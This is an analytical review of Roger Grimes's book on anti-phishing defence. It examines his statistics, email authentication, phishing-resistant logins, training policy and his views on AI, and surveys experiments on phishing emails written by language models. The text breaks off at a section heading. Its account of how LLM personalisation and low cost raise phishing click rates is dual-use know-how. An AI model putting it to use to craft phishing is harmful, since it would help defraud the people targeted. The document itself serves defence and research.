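# Roger A. Grimes's Fighting Phishing and AI-Generated Phishing

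## The book and its three layers of defence

Phishing is criminal deception over digital media, most often email. The criminal poses as a bank, a colleague or a supplier to get the victim to hand over a password, open a malicious file or send money. It is one form of social engineering, which is deceiving people into acting against their own interests through any channel, including by phone or in person. *Fighting Phishing* (2024), by Roger A. Grimes with John N. Just, is a 448-page manual on defending organisations against both. Grimes argues that policies, technical controls and staff training each let some attacks through, so an organisation needs all three.

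Grimes worked at Microsoft from 2007 to 2018 as a principal security architect, reviewing customers' defences and installing new ones. He also wrote a weekly security column for the magazines InfoWorld and CSO from 2005 to 2019, according to the World Economic Forum's profile *Roger A. Grimes*. In the book's Introduction he recalls realising in about 2016 that hackers and malware were still getting into all his customers' systems, whatever he installed. The cause was almost always social engineering, with unpatched software second. He came to see much of his work as "smoke and mirrors" and wrote a book about it, *A Data-Driven Defense*. Stu Sjouwerman, the chief executive of KnowBe4, read it and offered him a job in April 2018.

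KnowBe4 sells security awareness training, which teaches staff to recognise and report attacks, and accompanying simulated phishing tests. The company earns more when customers believe that deceived employees are their main weakness. Grimes is open about working for KnowBe4, and he held this belief before he joined. However, he first published the statistic he now cites for it in 2020, after joining.

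The book has 17 chapters in four parts: an introduction to the threat, policies, technical defences, and security awareness training. The training part is the longest, at 154 pages, compared with 106 for technical defences and 72 for policies, though it also includes chapters on reading web addresses and examining suspicious emails. Chapter 12, on designing training, is by Just.

### The 70% to 90% claim

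The book's priorities rest on one estimate. Chapter 14, *Fighting Spear Phishing*, opens by stating flatly that social engineering plays a part in 70% to 90% of successful compromises. Unpatched software is second, at 20% to 40%. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a particular person, team or organisation, often using information the attacker has gathered about the target.

Grimes made the estimate himself and described his method in KnowBe4's *Social Engineering & Phishing Cause 70-90% of Malicious Breaches*. He downloaded the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's breach database, which goes back to 2005 and covers more than 11.6 billion breached records. He sorted the incidents by the number of records involved and looked up the root cause of each. In KnowBe4's *Social Engineering Is the Number One Cybersecurity Problem by Far*, he concedes that for some incidents neither the database nor the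 related public reports gave a cause. If 30% of incidents had no known cause and social engineering figured in 80% of the rest, its true share could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. The database may also undercount social engineering, because a register of breached records omits crimes in which no data is taken, such as the theft of money with a fake invoice.

Many readers told Grimes in 2020 that his figure of 70% to 90% was insane. He has also acknowledged a wider range of 40% to over 90%, depending on the source, and in *We Do Not Talk Enough About Social Engineering and It's Hurting Us* (2022) he gave it as 50% to 92%. The wider ranges cover other people's reports, which define attacks and causes differently, while 70% to 90% is his own reading of the breach records.

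The share is much lower in the newest large incident reports. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Its figures leave out breaches caused by error or by insiders misusing their access. *M-Trends 2026* draws on 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and counts only cases where investigators could identify how the attackers got in.

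| First way in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing message | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Live deception, often by phone | 6% | 11% (voice only) |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% |

Outright deception thus accounts for about 22% of first entries in Verizon's data and 17% in Mandiant's. Other categories also include some deception, since a password recorded as stolen may have come from an earlier phishing email, and Verizon acknowledges this overlap. But even with the overlap, the claim is still wrong as a statement about first causes. If every Mandiant case that did not start with a software exploit had started with a deceived person, including the cases of bribed insiders and guessed passwords, deception would account for 68%.

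Verizon's broadest measure, the "human element", accounts for 62% of breaches. It includes much more than deception, though people sometimes cite it to support figures like Grimes's. In the 2025 edition's breakdown, as reproduced by DomainTools, credential abuse made up 32%, social actions 23%, errors 14% and interaction with malware 7%.

In *If You Think Social Engineering Is Bad, It's Going To Get Worse* (2025), Grimes wrote that sources that disagree with him either fail to count the whole world's population or are "co-mingling or sorting attack categories incorrectly". The first objection has some merit. Verizon excludes fraud against individuals, and it has expanded its bulk collection of data on large extortion campaigns, some of which exploit a single flaw in many organisations at once. The ranking also depends on the mix of cases. SecurityWeek reported that in Mandiant's cloud investigations,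 voice phishing led with 23%, while email phishing accounted for 15% and software exploits for only 6%. But 2025 was the sixth year running in which exploits topped Mandiant's list, so the disagreement predates the book. Grimes should have qualified the flat statement in Chapter 14.

### From share of attacks to share of risk

Even if the 70% to 90% figure were right, an organisation that defeated social engineering would not necessarily cut its risk by 70% to 90%. KnowBe4's *Comprehensive Anti-Phishing Guide*, an undated e-book on the same defences, comes close to assuming that it would. It states that if an organisation fails to mitigate social engineering, "nothing else matters".

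One difficulty is that Grimes's own percentages overlap. He gives 80% for social engineering and 33% for unpatched software, the figure he used in 2024. These add up to 113%, so at least 13% of attacks must involve both. For example, an employee might open a malicious attachment that exploits an unpatched flaw. Either patching or caution would have stopped that attack, so the same prevented breach can be counted under both defences.

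Attackers also change methods. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, Google's announcement of the findings, Kutscher (2026) attributes the fall to better automated controls and describes criminals moving to voice calls instead. Verizon's phishing share stayed at 16%, so the shift away from email is not universal. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, the median click rate was 1.4% by email and close to 2% by phone-based methods, which suggests why criminals might switch, although the phone figure comes from only 35 campaigns.

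A count of breaches also leaves out their cost. The share of risk that an anti-phishing programme removes is roughly L × e × (1 − s), where L is the share of all losses that social engineering causes, e is the share of those losses the programme blocks, and s is the share of blocked losses that return because attackers find another way in. If 80 of 100 breaches begin with deception and cost $50,000 each, while the other 20 cost $500,000 each, social engineering causes 80% of the breaches but only 29% of the losses. With e at 50% and s at 25%, the programme removes about 11% of total losses. If the two costs were swapped, it would remove about 37%.

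Real losses are harder to assign to a cause. Ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data for ransom, appeared in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). The median ransom paid was $139,875, and 69% of victims paid nothing, though a ransom is only part of what an attack costs. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the most common way in was access that a different criminal group had already gained (30%). Kutscher notes that such groups often get in through malicious advertisements or by tricking a user into running a command, so deception may have come one step earlier than the statistics show. This supports Grimes's case but doesn't quantify deception's share of the losses.

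Deception is one of the most common ways attackers get into an organisation, and no single control stops it. This premise is weaker than the book's, but it would support most of the advice just as well.

### Nine controls for one fake invoice

Chapter 3 of the book, *3x3 Cybersecurity Control Pillars*, begins with the imbalance between a defender, who has to be nearly perfect, and an attacker, who needs only one weakness. Grimes responds with a grid, which he also describes in a blog post announcing a webinar based on the book and sharing its title, *Fighting Phishing* (Grimes, 2024). In this grid, policy, technical and educational controls should each help prevent an attack, give early warning when prevention fails, and make recovery quick and cheap.

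An accounts clerk might receive an email that appears to come from a regular supplier, with an invoice attached and a note that the supplier has changed banks. Security staff call this business email compromise. Most of the measures below come from the KnowBe4 guide, but the calls to the bank are ordinary practice in responding to fraud.

| | Prevent | Detect early | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | Staff confirm any new payment or change of bank details by calling a number already on file | Staff must report suspect invoices, including ones they have paid, without fear of reprisal | A written plan names who calls the bank, the insurer and the outside investigators |
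| **Technical** | Mail filters and sender checks quarantine forged messages | A report button in the email program sends the message to the security team | The team removes matching emails from all inboxes and resets exposed passwords |
| **Education** | Accounts staff practise on simulated invoice fraud | Staff learn to report at once instead of deleting the email | The team turns the incident into new training and a new test |

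The callback matters most here because it protects the money even when the email is technically flawless, provided the clerk calls the number on file and not the one printed on the invoice. KnowBe4 wants senior management to back the rule so firmly that no employee feels able to skip it, even for an urgent request from the boss.

Early detection matters because one report can protect everyone else who received the message. KnowBe4 describes a security chief at a very large company whose team confirmed a week-long phishing campaign only after the 900th targeted employee reported it. By then the attackers had hundreds of passwords.

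The grid helps planners find gaps, such as a company with expensive filters but no plan for responding to a fraudulent payment. It doesn't show how much to spend on each cell. To find the best "cost/benefit" combination, as KnowBe4 asks, an organisation needs estimates of its own losses.

### What the email checks verify

An email carries two sender addresses. Mail servers return undeliverable messages to the envelope address, which the recipient may never see. The other is the "From" address shown on the screen. Criminals can forge both, and Chapter 7 covers three standards that make forgery harder. Each depends on records that the owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes in the domain name system, the internet's public directory.

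- **SPF** checks the sending server. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server compares the sender's network address with the list for the envelope domain.
- **DKIM** checks a digital signature. The sending server signs the message with a private key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with the public key that the signing domain has published.
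- **DMARC** checks that the results match what the reader sees. At least one of the other two checks must pass for the same domain that appears in the visible "From" address. The domain's owner also publishes a request for handling failures: do nothing, quarantine the message or reject it.

Protecting the visible address requires DMARC's comparison of domains, because a criminal can validly sign a message with the DKIM key of a domain they own while showing the victim somebody else's domain. KnowBe4's guide overstates what DKIM does when it says that DKIM itself protects the visible address.

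Suppose the supplier's real domain is "northfield-supplies", and the supplier has set up all three standards and asked for quarantine. A criminal sends the fake invoice from a rented server and puts the supplier's exact domain in the "From" line. If the envelope also carries the supplier's domain, SPF fails because the rented server is not on the supplier's list. If the envelope carries the criminal's own domain, SPF passes, but for the wrong domain. The criminal cannot create a valid DKIM signature for the supplier's domain without the supplier's private key. In either case, no check passes for the domain in the "From" line, so the email fails DMARC, and a receiving server that honours the supplier's request quarantines it.

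Now the criminal registers "northfeild-supplies", with two letters swapped, and sets up SPF, DKIM and DMARC for it. The server is on the list, the signature is valid and the domains match, so the message passes all three checks. This is the correct result, because the checks verify which domain sent an email, not whether its owner is honest. They also pass a message that a criminal sends from the supplier's real mailbox after breaking into it. In both cases, the clerk can still check the request by calling the supplier back.

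KnowBe4 advises organisations to quarantine messages that fail the checks rather than reject them, because legitimate messages routinely fail when somebody has misconfigured a server or altered an email in transit. As a result, a person may later have to decide whether a quarantined message is genuine.

### How a login can resist a fake page

Many phishing emails link to a copy of a real site's login page. These fake pages can get around ordinary multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password, often a six-digit code. The victim types the password and code into the fake page, the criminal's server forwards both to the real site within seconds, and the real site logs the criminal in.

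Phishing-resistant MFA, which Grimes includes among the endpoint defences in Chapter 9, leaves the victim with no code to type. Passkeys and hardware security keys are the common forms, and they work roughly as follows:

1. When the user enrols, the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that website's domain. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays with the user's device or passkey manager.
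2. At each login the site sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser tells the authenticator which domain it is really visiting. The authenticator looks for a key that belongs to that domain and, once the user approves, signs the challenge together with a record of the domain.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the domain and the challenge are its own.

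On a lookalike site, the process stops at the third step, since the authenticator has no key for that domain. Forwarding the real site's challenge does not help the criminal either, because the browser reports the fake domain. A password manager likewise offers a saved password only on the matching domain, but its protection is weaker because the user can still copy the password across by hand.

This protects the login and little else. If the account accepts a texted code as a fallback, an attacker can use the fake page to ask for the code. Mandiant describes a group it calls UNC3944 that phoned help desks, impersonated employees, and asked for password resets and changes to MFA settings. Another group, UNC6040, persuaded victims to authorise an attacker-controlled version of a legitimate business application. Nor does it help our accounts clerk, who can pay a fake invoice without seeing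 a login page.

### Written rules and the training calendar

The book's policy chapters move from general rules to specific ones, starting with an acceptable use policy, then anti-phishing rules, and then a policy for the training programme, with a sample for a fictional company called Acme. In the 2024 post, Grimes recommends that employees and contractors sign the acceptable use policy when they join and again every year. That policy covers habits such as locking the screen and never giving a password to someone who claims to be from IT.

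He also wants employers to set out in advance the consequences of failing a simulated phishing test, a harmless fake that they send to staff. In his six-step example, the first failure brings more training and the third a meeting with a supervisor. By the fifth, the employer locks down the employee's computer and adds a note to their official record, and from the sixth, human resources joins the discussion. Grimes adds that KnowBe4 prefers rewards and treats penalties as a last resort. This preference is practical, because an employee who fears punishment has a reason to hide a real mistake, and the whole middle column of the grid depends on people speaking up.

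The post recommends a training session of perhaps 30 to 60 minutes when employees join and once a year after that, with lessons of two to five minutes every month. Anyone who fails a test gets extra training. KnowBe4's guide recommends a similar minimum. According to the company's own data, not independent field studies, annual training alone does almost nothing, measurable benefit begins at quarterly sessions, and monthly is the "sweet spot". The guide also recommends sending tests at random times, so that one alert employee cannot warn the whole office, and making them harder as staff improve.

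Grimes is less settled on how often to test. His post recommends simulated phishing "monthly to weekly". The KnowBe4 guide recommends testing at least monthly, but its sample policy tells employees to expect tests bi-weekly. If that means every two weeks, the advice ranges from 12 to 52 fake phishing emails per employee a year. A company of 1,000 people would send between 12,000 and 52,000 a year, and its security team would have to separate employees' reports of these tests from reports of real attacks.

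## What Grimes says about AI, and how the book was received

*Fighting Phishing* gives little space to AI. The index lists artificial intelligence on four of the book's 448 pages. Pages 235–237 cover AI-based content filters, which are a defence, and page 269 is in a chapter on training. The section on filters is the only one in the contents list with AI in its title. Chapter 2 has 29 headings for kinds of attack and related terms, including calendar phishing and QR codes, but none for AI-written messages or deepfakes, which are AI-generated audio, images or video that imitate a real person.

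An index and a contents list can miss a passing discussion, and Chapter 2 could well mention faked voices in its section on phone phishing. The free samples from Wiley, the publisher, and O'Reilly, an online library, don't show whether the book has such a discussion. They leave out page 269, the list of warning signs on pages 94–102, and most of the index, including any entries for ChatGPT or deepfakes. But neither Grimes's summary of all 17 chapters in the Introduction nor Wiley's description of the book mentions AI. ChatGPT was already available when he wrote, since OpenAI released it in November 2022 and *Fighting Spear Phishing* cites a report from May 2023.

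### Filters for email, but not for phone calls

Chapter 10, *Advanced Defenses*, opens with filters. Grimes wants them both on the network and on each user's device, because he thinks any tool that stops a malicious message before a person reads it is worth having. He writes that many dozens of free and commercial systems can detect phishing, some of which use AI.

Conventional filters compare a message's sender, links and attachments with lists of known threats. AI-based filters typically learn patterns from large collections of phishing and ordinary mail, so they can flag a message that nobody has reported before. The fake invoice from "northfeild-supplies" passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, but an AI-based filter might still quarantine it because the domain is new and the message announces a change of bank.

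Grimes says the "only downside" is that most of these tools cover just email and maybe browsers. This is a larger downside than he suggests, because he also says it is "difficult to impossible" to filter text messages, phone calls, in-person scams and workplace apps such as Teams and Slack to the same level. In Chapter 9, *Endpoint Defenses*, he tells readers to extend filtering to other applications. For phone calls, he turns to testing, which he covers in sections of Chapters 10 and 16. Criminals are already moving to calls, as Mandiant found, and most filters miss them.

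Grimes also defines AI as the simulation of human intelligence, including the ability to produce new content beyond what anyone directly instructed. This definition fits a chatbot better than a filter, which only has to sort messages.

Page 269 is in a section on types of training in Chapter 11, *Security Awareness Training Overview*. Grimes may be describing how KnowBe4 was already using AI to choose lessons and tests for individual users, but a warning about AI-written phishing would fit the section equally well.

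### Spelling mistakes as a warning sign

Security trainers long taught staff to look for bad spelling and grammar, which a chatbot removes. The best indication of what pages 94–102 contain is the older *Comprehensive Anti-Phishing Guide*, which Grimes also wrote, according to KnowBe4's *Roger A. Grimes writes Comprehensive Anti-Phishing Guide*. The guide's policy section covers much the same topics as the book's Chapter 5. The guide also reproduces a 2021 sheet of 22 warning signs, among which KnowBe4 lists bad grammar and spelling.

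Most of the other signs still apply when a phishing email is fluently written. They include an unfamiliar sender, an email sent at 3 a.m., a reply to a message the recipient never sent, and a link whose real address differs from the one on the screen. Grimes's opening example in Chapter 1, a fake Microsoft password notice, can also be spotted without relying on bad English. He says the most obvious clue is the sender's address, which ends in .jp, the suffix for Japan.

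An organisation using the old sheet would therefore lose one of its 22 signs, though it may be the one staff find easiest to apply. In *The Rapid Advancement of Malicious AI Is Changing Cyberdefense Forevermore* (2025), Grimes wrote that KnowBe4 no longer teaches people to treat typos and grammatical errors as the primary sign of phishing.

### A scammer who can answer questions

Grimes wrote much more about AI on KnowBe4's blog. In *AI Does Not Scare Me* (Grimes, 2024), published on 22 January, shortly before the book, he expected AI to make social engineering worse. He wrote that clumsy messages were probably coming to an end because anyone could now produce a convincing message in a language they didn't speak. He also expected AI to supply the jargon of the victim's trade. Hotels and hospitals, for example, both use "census" to mean the number of occupied rooms or beds, which an outsider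 is unlikely to know.

Grimes worried more about scammers using chatbots to answer victims' questions than about deepfakes. He wrote that a large percentage of potential victims reply to the first message with a question. An accounts clerk might ask why a supplier has changed banks, and a scammer with poor English and no knowledge of the business would struggle to answer. With a chatbot, the scammer can paste in the question and get a fluent, plausible answer within seconds. Grimes said he didn't know how a victim could tell that answer from a real supplier's.

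Grimes's best point about AI is that a chatbot can easily answer people who reply to a phishing message. As he notes in Chapter 1, a single criminal could already send phishing messages to tens of millions of people a day, but answering the replies took time and skill. Now a clerk who is suspicious enough to write back and ask gets a reassuring answer, so a sensible precaution helps the criminal. The rule of calling the supplier back still works, because the criminal doesn't control the supplier's phone line.

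Grimes's evidence was a demonstration that KnowBe4 gave to employees and customers, which he said always silenced the room. The silence shows that the replies look realistic, but it doesn't measure how many more people would pay the invoice. He gave no figure for the share of victims who ask questions, and he acknowledged that nobody knew how much worse AI would make the problem.

He hoped defenders' AI would offset most of the harm. He reasoned that the "good actors" had invented AI, used it more than anyone else, and were building it into every security company's products. But inventing a technology doesn't guarantee an advantage in using it, and a scammer can use the same public chatbot as everybody else. The gap he describes in Chapter 10 is another problem, because an AI-based email filter can't offset a better phone scam if it has no access to the call.

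### The two-trait test

In April 2024 Grimes discussed the book in *Fighting off phishing* (N2K CyberWire, 2024), an episode of the podcast Hacking Humans. He said again that nobody knew how much worse AI would make cybercrime. If cybercrime was already 100 miles tall, he said, AI might add one mile or another hundred.

Grimes said that most phishing messages arrive unexpectedly and ask for something the recipient has never done before, at least for that requester. When a message has both traits, he advised verifying it through another method the recipient trusts more. His advice was the same whether or not a criminal used AI, because he expected both traits to remain either way. He added that with the right payment rules, an employee wouldn't make a secret transfer even if deepfaked colleagues asked for it, as they did in a $25 million fraud.

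The test is easy to remember and doesn't depend on how well a message reads. Four invented cases show where it works and where it fails:

| Message | Unexpected? | New request? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller claiming to be from IT asks for a login code | Yes | Yes | The employee checks and stops the fraud |
| A criminal in a supplier's mailbox sends the monthly invoice on time, with new bank details | No | Yes | No check, and the money goes |
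| A fake notice asks an employee to sign in to a service they use every day | Yes | No | No check, and the password goes |
| A new customer asks for a quotation on an unfamiliar form | Yes | Yes | The employee checks an honest request |

If either trait alone triggered a check, the test would catch both missed frauds, but staff would have to verify far more honest mail. For payments, the callback rule is better because it covers every change of bank details, including one that arrives with an expected invoice. Grimes said the traits apply to "most, not all" attacks. Joe Carrigan, one of the podcast's hosts, went further and said an unexpected, unusual request is "probably a scam". That would be a poor rule for recruiters and sales staff, who hear from honest strangers every day.

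AI could also weaken the test. Grimes's main worry in January was a chatbot that can hold a convincing conversation. Such a chatbot can exchange harmless messages with an employee for weeks before asking for anything, and by then a message from it is no longer unexpected. The criminal still has to ask for money, a password or access at some point, so an unusual request is the more lasting warning sign.

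### From reassurance to a prediction for 2026

In *New Book! How AI and Quantum Impact Cyber Threats and Defenses*, a post of 13 February 2026, Grimes wrote that he had covered AI attacks in every presentation since ChatGPT's release. For the first few years, he finished by telling audiences that criminals were unlikely to use AI to attack them because the old methods were "working just fine", which always got a laugh and a sigh of relief. This view probably explains why the book, which he wrote in 2023, has so little about AI.

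He stopped using the line in 2025, after watching AI tools improve between March and July. His November 2025 post describes how AI phishing developed. Chatbots made phishing messages fluent, and then voice cloning came to need only a few seconds of audio (he managed it with six). Criminals began using fake video in 2024, but they mostly had to record it in advance, so they couldn't easily answer a victim's questions. By 2025 software could imitate a face and voice live, and a chatbot could decide what the fake person said. He had feared this ability in January 2024, though without the imitated face and voice.

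Grimes estimated that criminals would need about a year to build all this into their tools, and he predicted that AI would drive most hacking attacks by the end of 2026. He cited AI tools that find software flaws and contests in which AI had overtaken human social engineers. These examples show what AI can do, but the prediction also depends on how quickly criminals adopt it, and he gave no data for the one-year estimate. He acknowledged that his timing might be slightly off.

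His wording also makes the prediction hard to check. In the November post he wrote both that AI would drive most attacks and that most hacking would be "AI-enabled", which could include a criminal who asks a chatbot to correct an email. In February 2026 he wrote that most malicious hacking would move "from human hands to AI bots" and increasingly realistic deepfakes. If he meant that bots would run most attacks themselves, that is a far stronger claim, and it could fail even if the weaker one comes true. The 2026 reports from Verizon and Mandiant can't be used to test which version is right, because they cover attacks only up to the end of 2025. Even a good investigator may not be able to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a particular email.

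At the same time, Grimes became more hopeful about defence. He said in the November post that for the first time in his 38-year career he had hope that defenders would do better than attackers. His reasons were much the same as in January 2024, and the products he praised were his employer's. One of his examples is weak. Users fail more simulated phishing tests when KnowBe4's AI chooses them, and Grimes counts this as a benefit because each failure brings more training. But a higher failure rate shows only that the AI picks more effective lures, not whether the extra training helps users resist real attacks.

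The February post announced Grimes's 16th book on cybersecurity, *How AI and Quantum Impact Cyber Threats and Defenses*, which he wrote in a couple of months. One part of the book covers AI, with chapters on the technology itself, attacks that use AI, attacks against AI systems, and defences. The book also covers quantum computers, which could eventually break much of today's encryption.

### Friendly reviews and few others

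The fullest review of *Fighting Phishing* is by Ben Rothke, a security manager at the advertising technology company Tapad, in *Ben's Book of the Month* on the website of the RSA Conference, a security industry event. He calls the book "very practical and actionable" and singles out its advice on what to do after a successful attack. He doesn't mention AI, but he observes that people still fall for phishing emails with spelling and grammar mistakes, which is a reason not to assume that criminals need perfect prose.

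Rothke also says that only Part One is really about phishing, while the rest applies to information security generally. He means this as praise, since good phishing defence needs a sound foundation. But he overstates this, because the later parts have whole chapters on anti-phishing policies, deceptive web addresses and spear phishing. His remark is fair for much of the technical advice, such as patching and limiting administrator rights, which a company would need even if phishing disappeared.

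Grimes argues for buying the book by comparing its $28 price with the average cost of a business email compromise, nearly $6 million, a figure from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The book's price is the smallest part of the cost, because an organisation that follows the advice also has to pay for software, training and staff time. The benefit depends on how many attacks those measures stop.

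In another *Ben's Book of the Month*, his equally favourable review of the 2026 book, Rothke says he has known Grimes for many years and has reviewed several of his books.

The Hacking Humans hosts were just as approving, and Carrigan told listeners that KnowBe4 sponsors the show. He agreed "100%" with Grimes that annual training is almost useless. But he challenged the common saying, echoed at the start of Grimes's Chapter 3, that attackers need to be right only once. Carrigan pointed out that an attacker must complete many steps to get inside, and the defender has a chance to stop the attack at each one. This is a good argument for the "detect early" column of Grimes's grid.

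Other responses have little substance. CyberMaterial, a subscription newsletter, called the book a "complete, layered strategy" in October 2025. Sjouwerman (2024), in *KnowBe4's Cybersecurity Experts Shine at Barnes & Noble in New York City*, promoted it alongside *FAIK*, a book on deepfakes and AI deception by Grimes's colleague Perry Carpenter. The post describes both books inaccurately, giving Grimes's the wrong subtitle and calling Carpenter's a study of financial systems and information security.

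The online bookseller Lex lists a Goodreads score of 4.4 out of 5, based on 15 ratings. Two additional one-star ratings would lower it to 4.0. Independent criticism is scarce. Neither Rothke nor the podcast's hosts questioned the 70% to 90% claim, and Carrigan repeated it as fact.

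## Studies of phishing written by AI

Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make phishing more fluent, more personal and cheaper to send in bulk. The experiments show most clearly that LLMs cut costs. Personal details also increase clicks, though by less than the headline figures suggest. There is little evidence that better prose alone persuades more people.

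### More personal

For *Engineered Persuasion*, a survey published in September 2026, Francia, Hansen and colleagues asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails about their own jobs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the emails at four levels of detail, and each worker saw two from each level. The first level named only the workplace. The second added the worker's name and job title, the third added their duties, and the fourth added a colleague and a shared project. The workers rated how convincing each email was from 0 to 100 and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

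The average score rose from 56.6 at the barest level to 64.3 at the fullest, and the share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%. The clearest increase came with the addition of the colleague and the project. At both middle levels, about 36% said they would open the link, too close to the barest level to rule out chance. Everyone knew the emails were simulated phishing, so these percentages don't predict behaviour in a real inbox. The survey measures the effect of extra detail, but it can't measure the effect of using AI because it included no human-written emails.

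Its most worrying result is that, among workers who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the personal detail increased, while more chose to delete it. A security team might therefore take longer to notice a personalised campaign. But personal details can also backfire, and about a third of the workers' comments on them were negative, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. For example, one worker who never writes lesson plans received an email about them.

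*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, May 2026) reported on nearly 18,000 emails that five LLMs had written from the public Instagram posts of 200 people. The researchers asked 70 other people to rate a sample for quality and suspiciousness on five-point scales, and sent none of the emails to the targets. One group saw LLM-written phishing, the other saw real phishing from an Anti-Phishing Working Group database, and both saw some ordinary office emails. Average suspicion was 2.75 for the LLM emails and 4.44 for the real phishing. The first group found the LLM emails slightly less suspicious than the ordinary ones, which averaged 3.11.

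This comparison favours the AI in two ways. The real phishing came from a collection of reported messages, so it may lack the most convincing examples, which nobody recognised as phishing. The raters also couldn't tell whether the personal details were true. An LLM email typically used only one or two facts from the target's posts, and the model invented most of the other names and places. The real target might have noticed the false details, as the worker with no lesson plans did.

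To find out whether people actually click, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a field experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university. They presented it in August 2026 at the USENIX Security Symposium, a research conference. They compared four kinds of email:

- LLMs wrote personalised emails to 3,310 people, using web pages they found by searching for each person's address. The click rate was 10.0%.
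- A senior researcher wrote personalised emails to 100 people from the same kind of information. The click rate was 24.2%.
- An LLM wrote one generic email, an invitation to a survey, for 2,165 people. The click rate was 3.7%.
- The researchers adapted a generic password-reset email from earlier training for 2,166 people. The click rate was 4.1%.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that LLM personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. However, the personalised emails went only to employees with public information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

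| Public information about the employee | Personalised, by LLM | Generic, by LLM | Generic, by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A moderate amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None | not sent | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Across the first three rows, the average click rate is about 10.4% for personalised emails, 6.8% for the LLM's generic email and 4.9% for the human-written one. Personalisation raised clicks by about half compared with the LLM's generic email and roughly doubled them compared with the human-written one. Even these increases are uncertain, because each generic figure in those rows comes from only about 100 people.

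Personalising the email made almost no difference among employees with the most public information. The models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details when they had a long profile. Well-known academics may also be warier of flattering emails from strangers.

The human-written personalised emails did much better than the LLM-written ones. Only 99 of them were delivered, so their true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above 10%. But the LLMs were small models that the researchers ran on their own hardware, and in an informal trial ChatGPT wrote better profiles. The university had also warned staff about the exercise, which probably lowered every click rate.

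### More fluent

The German experiment's closest test of fluency is its comparison of two generic emails, one written by an LLM and one by a human. The LLM's email did no better. The comparison doesn't isolate fluency, however, because one email was a survey invitation and the other a password reset, which appeal to people for different reasons.

In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) compared LLM-written emails with emails written by communications professionals. Lateral phishing comes from inside the organisation, typically from a colleague's hijacked account. They sent simulated phishing emails to about 9,000 staff and student workers at a large public university and logged who opened them, clicked the link or entered login details. Overall, the LLM emails were as effective as the professionals'. The two performed about equally when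 the sender appeared to be a supervisor, and the LLM did significantly better with an email tied to current events at the university.

Earlier models had lagged behind people. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails written by GPT-4 with emails that people designed using psychological techniques. Czybik and colleagues summarise this 112-person experiment as finding click rates of up to 44% for GPT-4's emails and up to 79% for the human-designed ones.

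AI's ability to match a professional writer is impressive, but most criminals don't write that well to begin with. Fluency should help most when a criminal with poor English uses a chatbot to fix a clumsy message. None of these experiments measured that benefit, because none sent the same story in both bad and good English.

### Cheaper to scale

In the German experiment, each personalised LLM email cost less than $0.03 and took about 45 seconds of computing, while the senior researcher needed seven minutes per email. At the observed click rates, that came to about 30 cents per click for the LLMs and about 29 minutes per click for the researcher. A criminal with thousands of targets would choose the LLM even though its emails are less convincing, but one pursuing a single finance director would have little reason to, because writing a more convincing email by hand takes only seven minutes.

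The best-known figures on cost and clicks come from an older experiment, first published in December 2024 as *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). The journal version is by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university mailing lists and flyers, for what they described as a study of targeted marketing emails. They then divided them at random into four groups:

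| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Generic spam, edited to get past filters | 12% |
| One email by human experts, aimed at academics | 54% |
| Individual emails by AI | 54% |
| Individual emails by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

With about 25 people in each group, the true click rate for the AI emails could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The AI emails cost about four cents each, while researching and writing a comparable one by hand took 34 minutes.

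Heiding and colleagues also estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They assume that human experts spend 30 minutes on each recipient, although the experts in the experiment wrote one email for their whole group. Spread over 25 people, 30 minutes comes to just over a minute each, about the time they assume for AI. The researchers reasonably object that one email wouldn't suit a larger, more varied audience. The saving therefore depends on how varied the targets are, and a criminal attacking one profession may save much less.

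The profit estimate also depends on the share of clicks that earn the criminal money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible data on this, so they used sales rates from legitimate online marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9%. A criminal would recover the $16,120 cost of building the AI system after 2,832 targets at the highest rate and 45,860 at the lowest.

Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report also compares a 54% click rate for AI phishing with 12% for ordinary phishing. Both numbers match Heiding's experiment, which had already been public for months, so it is very probably the source. In *SoK*, a review of 56 studies, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) repeat the two numbers as an industry figure for "AI-enabled phishing operations" and traditional campaigns. If the figures come from Heiding's experiment, they describe university volunteers rather than victims of real criminals, and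 they compare personalised AI emails with generic spam. In that experiment, the AI emails had no higher click rate than emails written by human experts.

### What happens after the click

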